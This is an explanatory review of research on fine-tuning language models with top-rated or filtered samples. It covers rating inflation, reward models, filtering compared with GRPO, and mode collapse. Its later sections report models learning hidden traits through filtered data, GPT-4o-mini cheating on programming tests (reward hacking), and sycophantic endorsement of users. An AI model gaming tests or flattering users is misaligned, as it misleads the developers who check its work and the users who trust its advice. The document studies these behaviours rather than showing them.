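They had reason to be careful. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on conversations from public users scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testers, did so in only 43.7%. In a live test, version 12 barely changed how many people engaged, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. It also used far more emoji. The researchers blame reinforcement learning against the reward model rather than the filter, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

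## What has fine-tuning on the best-rated samples done to models?

Fine-tuning a model on answers that people preferred does not always make people prefer the resulting model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several training methods using the same human judgements, and the model trained with the simplest filter scored below the model it started from.

### AlpacaFarm

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This starting model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair. Four methods used those choices in different ways:

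- Binary FeedME fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred answer from every pair. It takes its name from OpenAI's method but has no top box, so it amounts to best-of-2 with a person choosing.
- Expert iteration used the choices to train a reward model. The starting model then answered 20,000 further instructions several times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. This worked best with 16 answers per instruction.
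- Best-of-1024 used the same reward model to pick answers to the test instructions, without any further training.
- PPO trained the starting model by reinforcement learning against the reward model.

Crowdworkers then compared each method's answers to 805 test instructions with answers from text-davinci-003. In a parallel version, language models replaced the people in both training and testing.

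| Method | Win rate, people | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

With 805 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Binary FeedME's loss of 6.4 points with human judges is therefore probably real, though it lost nothing in simulation. Expert iteration's gain of 1.4 points with human judges could easily be chance, but its gain of 5.2 points in simulation is less likely to be.

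Binary FeedME gained so little because its selection was weak. If quality follows a normal distribution, the better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. People also make mistakes when choosing, and a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of others only 66% of the time. Someone who picks the better of two answers that often, regardless of how far apart they are in quality, gains just 0.18 standard deviations. A reward model learns from thousands of choices, so one person's mistake matters less, and it can score 16 answers as easily as two. Dubois and colleagues likewise suggest that learning a reward model may be important.

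That explains a small gain but not a loss. Further supervised fine-tuning may itself have done some damage, since a version trained on example answers for all 52,000 available instructions also scored lower with human judges (40.7%) than the starting model. Fine-tuning on a randomly chosen answer from each pair would separate the effect of selecting the preferred answers from the effect of more training.

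A method closer to top-rated filtering did no better. The researchers adapted an algorithm called Quark, which repeatedly sampled answers and sorted them into bins by reward. Their version trained only on the top bin, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rewards of the samples rose during training, but the trained model won only 35.6% of simulated comparisons, about the same as the starting model.

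Selection also made answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. The best of 16 averaged 565 when the reward model was trained on human judgments and 570 when it was trained on simulated ones. Crowdworkers had preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the one containing a list in 69%. After expert iteration, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 458 characters, so it gained about 63% of the length that selection added. It gained only about a fifth of the extra wins that selection produced with human judges, although that fraction is very uncertain.

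Length alone was not enough to win comparisons. Binary FeedME's answers, at 371 characters, were longer than the starting model's, and LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning wrote 950 characters on average but won 6.5% of the time. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether any of the methods had made answers more accurate. In one of their examples, the PPO model turned a one-line answer about who made Berlin into a paragraph that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

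### A cut-off against weighting by score

A developer can also keep every sample and give the better ones more weight. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, compared this with using a cut-off. They used BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a plan for a picture before drawing it. They generated about 100 pictures for each of about 3,500 prompts of kinds that such models often get wrong, such as "a cat on top of a bird" or a sign with particular words on it. A second model scored each picture by estimating the probability that it matched its prompt.

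The filter kept the 57.1% of samples that scored at least 0.5 and weighted them equally. The alternative trained on every sample but weighted each one by e^(5r), where r is its normalised score. If r runs from 0 to 1, a picture with a perfect score counts about 12 times as much as one at the cut-off. Higher is better in every column of the table.

| Training data | Objects | World knowledge | Text in pictures | Diversity |
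|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Samples scoring 0.5 or more | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| All samples, weighted by score | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

Filtering brought almost no improvement, while weighting helped on every quality test shown here and improved text rendering ninefold. The researchers conclude that the gains came from how training used the score rather than from filtering on it. But they tried only one cut-off, and it was lenient. A filter that keeps 57.1% of samples can make any kind of picture at most 1.75 times as common, whereas the weighting also favoured excellent pictures over acceptable ones. A cut-off of 0.95 might have closed some of the gap. However, most scores lay near 0 or 1, so many of the pictures that passed must have scored well above 0.5, and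 the lenient cut-off may not explain the whole gap.

### When filtering keeps up with reinforcement learning

Researchers have often used rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Lambert lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 among the projects that did so. Since 2025 the usual opponent has been group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer the weight

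(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The formula also changes how much each prompt counts. When an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, filtering gives a prompt influence proportional to a, the share of its group that is correct. Under GRPO, the total weight on the prompt's correct answers is proportional to √(a(1 − a)). A prompt with seven correct answers out of eight therefore has seven times the influence of a prompt with one under filtering, but the same influence under GRPO. GRPO avoids much of the drift towards easy prompts that filtering causes.

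Even so, simple filtering can come close. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics problems. In each iteration, a model answered 1,024 problems four times each, a program checked the answers, and the filtering method, RAFT, trained the model on the correct ones. A variant called RAFT++ added two refinements from reinforcement learning. It corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers, and it limits how far a single update can move a token's probability. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

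| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On the larger model, plain filtering achieved 88% of GRPO's gain, and RAFT++ achieved 99%. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy under RAFT++, since a model trained only on its own successes soon stops trying different approaches.

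They also traced most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler reinforcement learning method to the prompts it ignores. Training on problems that the model had answered wrongly every time hurt performance. GRPO gives those problems no weight, and a filter for correct answers drops them too. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) goes further and argues that GRPO in effect amounts to repeated filtering and supervised fine-tuning, partly because it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

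Chaudhry's controlled comparison from October 2026, *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. In its artificial task, a model takes a range of whole numbers, applies several filters and transformations, and reports a single result such as a count or a median. Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompt sets, each with about 100 prompts or fewer. For filtered fine-tuning, the model answered each prompt 192 times before training and was then trained on the correct answers. GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for filtered fine-tuning on each prompt set but only one for GRPO, which should have favoured filtered fine-tuning.

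| Prompts | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Mixed, without those that were always or never solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtering hardly changed its accuracy. These figures are for a model that picks its most probable token each time. When the model sampled at temperature 1.0, filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But rewarding the model merely for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy at that temperature to 60.3%. The filter may therefore have taught the model mostly to finish its answers properly.

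Hard problems account for most of the difference between GRPO and the filtered models. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter. On hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, the filtered models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts 58.0%. This uneven weighting of prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO also scored 8.4 points higher when all the training prompts were easy. Removing the prompts from which GRPO learns nothing did not improve the filtered models.

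Stale samples are another likely cause. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering, each on new answers from the latest model, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of GRPO's lead on the same prompts. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 rounds of sampling instead of three, or differences in how prompts are weighted. Xiong and colleagues resampled in every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, which probably explains much of their filter's success. Chaudhry's results cover one artificial task and one model, with three runs per condition, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks or models.

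In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but did not teach it to solve new kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts, the starting model already solved 98% of a sample of test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96 to 97%.

### Narrow outputs

Text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's FeedME models, became known for answering a question almost the same way every time. When users asked it whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer, even at temperature 1. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. If a user rewrote a sentence in the middle of the answer, the continuation usually still ended with the same line, that each individual must decide. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became varied.

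When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the answers of davinci, an older model without this fine-tuning, were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more common. When the prompt looked like a Python program printing a random number, text-davinci-002 also produced a fairly even spread. Its outputs were most often narrow when the prompts were questions or instructions, which probably resemble the prompts OpenAI used for fine-tuning.

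Selection for top ratings could produce this result. If raters consistently accept a noncommittal answer to an awkward question, each round of selection makes that answer more common. But the narrowness could also come from the models that supplied the samples. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If reinforcement learning had already made some of them narrow, FeedME may only have passed that narrowness on. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by people, which could have been repetitive too.

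Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO, does not establish what fine-tuning on the best-rated samples did to the earlier model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a post from researchers at the company Conjecture, reports that text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the researchers found that the base model was not consistently more varied than either fine-tuned model. They suggest that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps a model's outputs close to their original spread, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. They also argue that the samples used to train text-davinci-002 probably did not cause its lack of variety, since a model trained with RLHF was varied. That inference is weak, because text-davinci-003 came out later and may not resemble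 the models that wrote text-davinci-002's training samples.

A commenter on the post objected to its measurement, which was how evenly a model spreads probability over its next token. A model can vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story the same way. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was far worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poetry and kept producing greeting-card verse. The two models may therefore have been narrow in different ways, which a test based on random numbers would miss.

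The image-generation study provides a cleaner measurement because it includes a version trained on the model's own samples without selecting among them. Chen and colleagues scored diversity by how much pictures for the same prompt differed from one another, regardless of quality. Diversity fell from 0.209 to 0.134 with the filter, and to 0.143 when the model trained on all its samples equally. Nearly nine-tenths of the loss occurred without any selection by score. A developer who compared only the original and filtered models would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the filter.

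### Traits that pass through a filter unseen

Raters can reject only what they notice, so a hidden trait can pass through a filter. Two experiments from 2025 show that models can learn such traits from filtered data.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose cats more often than before. It had never seen the instruction about cats, so the preference must have come from the numbers. Later work found that the effect depends on the digits the first model would not have picked without the instruction, and that leaving those digits out of training removes the effect.

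Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models but only patchily in open ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated why. LoRA is a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

B and A are two narrow matrices, α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the same model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves when asked about favourite animals. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

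| LoRA rank | Same opening instruction in the test | No opening instruction in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference was strong only at middling LoRA ranks and only when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights. The best rank varied by animal, a preference for dolphins never appeared, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Switching off the LoRA addition at the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction removed most of the preference.

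Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as fragile, and their evidence is convincing for open models. The evidence is less reassuring for OpenAI's models, because the effect there was strong and consistent and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments also tested harmless preferences, mostly for animals, and filtered outputs by format rather than quality. They show that a filter can miss a trait completely, but not how often filtering for top-rated outputs passes on traits that matter.

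The second experiment involved cheating on tests, which developers do worry about. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used simple programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the test's mistaken answer for that input. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, chose honest ones, and used an AI judge to help remove any remaining cheats. They also checked by hand and found two or three cheats that the judge had missed. That left 146 honest solutions, each with the model's reasoning.

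The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, all of which had honest final answers. The model cheated less afterwards when the training data kept the instruction that encouraged cheating. When they removed that instruction, it cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning.

The reasoning explains at least part of this. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In some cases it considered writing a workaround before solving the problem properly. It would presumably think about the tests less without the instruction to cheat. The solutions came from p(y | x) with that instruction in the prompt x, but training paired them with a prompt that lacked it, so the model learned to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.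 A filter on final answers could not correct for that because the problem was in the reasoning.

Subliminal learning may also have contributed. The researchers expected that a purely subliminal effect would not transfer to a different base model, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But in every case, the version trained without the instruction cheated more than the version trained with it, so the effect was not purely subliminal. The GPT-4.1 results also suggest that honest examples can still outweigh suspicious reasoning when a model already cheats a lot.

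The result depends on the change of prompt, which resembles a common technique. Developers sometimes generate answers with an instruction and then train on those answers without it, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were always there. Filtering the answers before training does not guarantee that the model learns only the intended effects of the instruction. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat on tests, and they confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They also did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the honest solutions alone can pass on a tendency to cheat.

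## Which changes to rating and filtering help?

Describing the top category so that few outputs truly fit it is the change with the best evidence, and one of the easiest to make. Other changes address differences in raters' leniency, the loss of hard prompts or the influence of flattery on ratings, but most of them create a new problem.

### Labels for the top category

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a 90-day randomised trial on the labour market where Filippas and colleagues had measured rating inflation. Clients who closed a job saw one extra, private question about the freelancer, with six possible answers scored from 0 to 5. The platform randomly assigned each client to one version of the question.

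| Question | Top answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, numbers only | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Compared with others you have hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| Same, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.78 |
| Same, with answers in random order | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.46 |
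| Compared with your expectations | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

On the numbered scale, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, while the top answer on the worded scales never drew more than 35.8%. The first two versions asked the same question, so the difference between them came from the wording of the answers. If ratings were free of error and quality followed a normal distribution, keeping only the top-rated outputs would raise average quality by 0.34 standard deviations when 80.6% of outputs get the top rating, and by 1.04 when 35.8% do.

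Garg and Johari also checked whether top ratings predicted rehiring. Freelancers with the top number were 1.18 times as likely as average to work for the same client again, and those rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. Because about four in five freelancers got a 5, their rehiring rate could hardly exceed 1.24 times the average (1/0.806). The observed 1.18 is close to that limit, so clients were using the numbers sensibly but giving too many 5s.

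Average scores on the new questions did not rise during the trial, but scores from clients who gave at least ten ratings rose gradually, by perhaps a point after 100 ratings. A paid rater could rate 100 outputs within days. "The best I've seen" also means more from someone who has read ten thousand answers than from a newcomer, so scores still need adjusting for rater severity after relabelling.

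### The length of the scale

Changing only the numbers on the rating scale does much less. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The tasks ranged from judging whether two sentences meant the same thing to rating summaries and chatbot answers. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement. The figures for one person are calculated from the figures for the average of 12 people, using the formula for averaging independent ratings.

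| Scale | Reliability, average of 12 people | Reliability, one person | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

With one rating per output, the step from 0.57 to 0.65 would increase a filter's gain in quality by about 7%. Even that improvement may not be real, because one or two unusual raters could have caused the dip at 0–10. The dip came almost entirely from the six men, whose panel reliability fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836, while the six women's stayed at 0.93. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions and the source closest to ordinary chatbot use of the six, people and models also agreed best on the 0–10 scale.

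Raters could give fractions such as 4.5 on every scale, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than the number of categories. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a longer scale would reduce a ceiling effect.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Suppose that a rater's impression of an output is

quality + b × length − severity + error,

where b is a liking for long answers that all raters share. As in a ranking, severity cancels out when one person compares two outputs. The ceiling disappears as well, because someone who would give both outputs a 7 can still say which is better. The length term cancels only if the outputs are equally long, so shared biases survive.

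Comparisons also don't measure answers against an absolute standard. Lambert notes that every answer in a comparison may be wrong and that models can still learn from the choice. This is true of a reward model, which learns what makes one answer better than another, but if every answer is wrong, supervised fine-tuning on the winner would teach the model a wrong answer.

Ratings and direct comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, either. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both 1-to-7 ratings and direct comparisons of answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. Across 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time, but they favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 27.5%, the ratings tied but the comparison produced a winner, and in 17.5% the comparison tied but the ratings differed. Comparisons produced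 a winner in two-thirds of the pairs with tied ratings. Many of those ties may have been between answers rated 7, since people gave a large share of answers that score.

Among pairs where ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, though, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also think that people weigh qualities differently in the two tasks, but their evidence on how is mixed. They write in their summary that people reward dense answers when rating and accurate answers when comparing, but in one of their examples, people marked down a dense answer when rating and chose it when comparing.

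Whether evaluators rate or compare answers can change which filter seems to work better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the picks with text-davinci-003's answers, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, against 5.3 for the ratings-trained one. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons may overestimate the benefit of training on them, and the experiment doesn't show which method comes closer to what users want.

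### Keeping only clear preferences

Llama 2's reward model agreed with annotators much more often when their preference was clear, so an obvious fix is to discard the unclear cases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this. Annotators compared responses from two models and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta used only pairs from the first two categories to train its reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one without a reward model.

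Keeping only pairs with a clear difference also applies a cut-off to a rating scale, but here the rating describes the gap between two responses. An annotator's general leniency still cancels out, but the filter favours annotators who more readily call differences clear. If one annotator calls 80% of differences clear and another calls 20% clear, the first supplies 80% of the retained pairs from an equal workload. Confident annotators can also disagree with each other, as in HelpSteer2, where raters sometimes called opposite responses in a pair significantly better.

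Unlike a top-box cut-off, the rule keeps a poor response that beats a terrible one and drops a pair of excellent responses that differ slightly. As models improve, the rule drops more of these close pairs, even though they could teach a reward model to tell excellent answers from very good ones. Drawing the two responses from different models helps keep the gaps wide.

*RS-DPO* (2024) automates the rule by sampling several answers per prompt and training on pairs whose reward-model scores differ by more than a threshold. It reports better results than PPO or rejection sampling. The better of its two reward models spread its scores more widely, so more pairs passed the same threshold. A fixed gap, like a fixed rating, therefore means different things with different scorers.

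Researchers disagree about whether wide gaps between paired answers are desirable. According to Lambert, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from one about a fiftieth of its size, on the theory that the difference between the answers matters more than their source. *Less is More* (2025), a comparison of ways to select pairs, cites earlier work with the opposite view, that models learn more from nearly equal answers.

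### Choosing within each prompt

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 responses per prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Choosing the best response to each prompt stops easy prompts from displacing hard ones. For Llama 3's programming data, Meta instead had earlier versions of the model give each response one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only responses with both points. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts.

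Meta's remedy was to revise responses to the hardest prompts until they earned both points, and it says this gave the best results. Revision keeps prompts that a filter would lose, but it takes more computing and relies more heavily on the judge. A response rewritten until the judge approves may be correct, or it may still have flaws the judge misses. Running the code is a safer check where possible. In a separate set of programming exercises, Meta gave its model the error messages from failed tests and had it revise its work. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

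Choosing the best response to each prompt keeps a bad response when all the responses to that prompt are bad. Adding a minimum score removes these responses, but hard prompts are then lost again. Lambert's practical exercises include a test of whether selection helps, in which a second model is trained on randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. If it does as well as the model trained on the selected responses, selecting by score isn't helping.

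### Using the scores below the top

Weighting samples by score preserves the difference between a 6 and a 1, and it worked better than a lenient cut-off for image generation. However, it gives the most weight to whatever the scorer overrates, and it doesn't train the model to avoid bad outputs.

DPO and KTO do use the bad answers. KTO suits a rating scale particularly well because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair. DPO has a side effect, however. As Lambert explains, it often makes both answers less likely and widens the gap by lowering the rejected one further. To counter this, Meta trained Llama 3 on a combined objective:

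loss = contrast + α × imitation.

The contrast term shrinks as the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The imitation term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. Meta set its weight, α, to 0.2.

Learning from low ratings makes mistaken low ratings more harmful. If people give a 2 to an honest answer they didn't want to hear, filtering for top-rated outputs leaves it out of the training data, but DPO or KTO trains the model against it.

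### Adding a second criterion

If an output must also pass a second, independent check, its chance of entering the data is the two pass rates multiplied together. Suppose that 60% of users give flattering answers a 7 and 30% give candid ones a 7. On ratings alone, flattering answers are twice as likely to pass. Now suppose the second check is whether the other person in the user's dispute would accept the answer, and that 20% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones pass it. The combined rates are then 12% for flattering answers and 21% for candid ones, so candid answers are more likely to enter the data.

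Developers can also keep examples that meet either of two criteria, instead of requiring both. When Meta pruned Llama 3's training data, it kept examples that ranked in the top quarter of reward-model scores or got the maximum score from a Llama judge. The two scorers often disagreed. If two independent criteria each accept 25% of examples, accepting either keeps 44% and requiring both keeps 6%. Accepting either recovers good examples that one scorer missed, but it also keeps bad ones that one scorer overrated, which requiring both would remove.

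Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a strict rule of the second kind against sycophancy in personal advice. Their method needs no human ratings. Given a user's account of a conflict, a frozen copy of the model names three other people whom the user's actions affect. For someone who wants AI to write their conference reviews, these included the authors of the papers and the user's partner. The model being trained then writes ten responses, some of them from those people's points of view. The frozen copy judges whether each person, and the user, would accept or veto each response. Training uses the same combined objective as Llama 3, with α at 0.5, and prefers responses that everyone accepts to responses that anyone vetoes. (The paper's "rejection sampling" is a separate step during testing, which replaces replies that ignore the user's question.)

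The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, among replies that clearly endorsed or criticised it.

| Version | Advice questions | Stated intentions to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Prompted to consider other people | 68.1% | 12.7% |
| Trained on its own favourite responses | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| Trained with vetoes | 48.6% | 2.8% |
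| Target | 49.6% (human answers) | 0% |

The third version went through the same procedure but picked the response it preferred from each pair, so the improvement came from the vetoes, not from extra training or more varied candidates. The rates for the starting model are rough estimates because only 115 of its 1,000 replies to advice questions took a clear side.

The imitation term seems to account for much of the drop in how often the model endorsed users. In tuning runs on advice questions, the model endorsed users 80.2% of the time with no imitation, 57.3% with α at 0.5 and 33.2% with α at 0.8. But more imitation also made the model more likely to reply as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. The share of such replies rose from 0.6% without imitation to 12.9% at the highest setting. An extra round of training reduced the problem in the final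 model.

Other drawbacks are harder to remove. The trained model more often blamed users whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the right. Endorsement also fell with each pass, from 83.4% after the first to 45.0% after the third, so the developer has to know when to stop. The researchers tuned their settings on human answers to similar questions, which a developer may not have. A second criterion can also easily push the retention rate to zero. When the researchers tried the unchanged procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people vetoed every response, leaving nothing to learn from. Adjusting the prompts and settings fixed this.

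The simulated people may also reflect the model's stereotypes about how a partner or colleague would react. The vetoes replaced human ratings, so the experiment doesn't test a filter that requires both a 7 from the user and acceptance by everyone else.

### Ratings after the consequences

A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and a chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting the satisfaction rating later, after the user has talked to an advice chatbot, made a decision and seen a simulated outcome. Either a person or a language model can give the rating. The researchers fine-tuned several open models this way and compared the approach with immediate feedback.

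Simulated outcomes are immediate and easy to get, but they are only as accurate as the simulator. If users wait for real outcomes before rating, fewer will respond and luck will affect their ratings. If good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50%, and users judge only by the result, each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad advice by just 1.4. That is still better than filtering on immediate ratings that are the same for good and bad advice.

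Later ratings would probably catch the kind of advice that Claude users regretted after acting on it. They would help less with false beliefs that users never realize are false.
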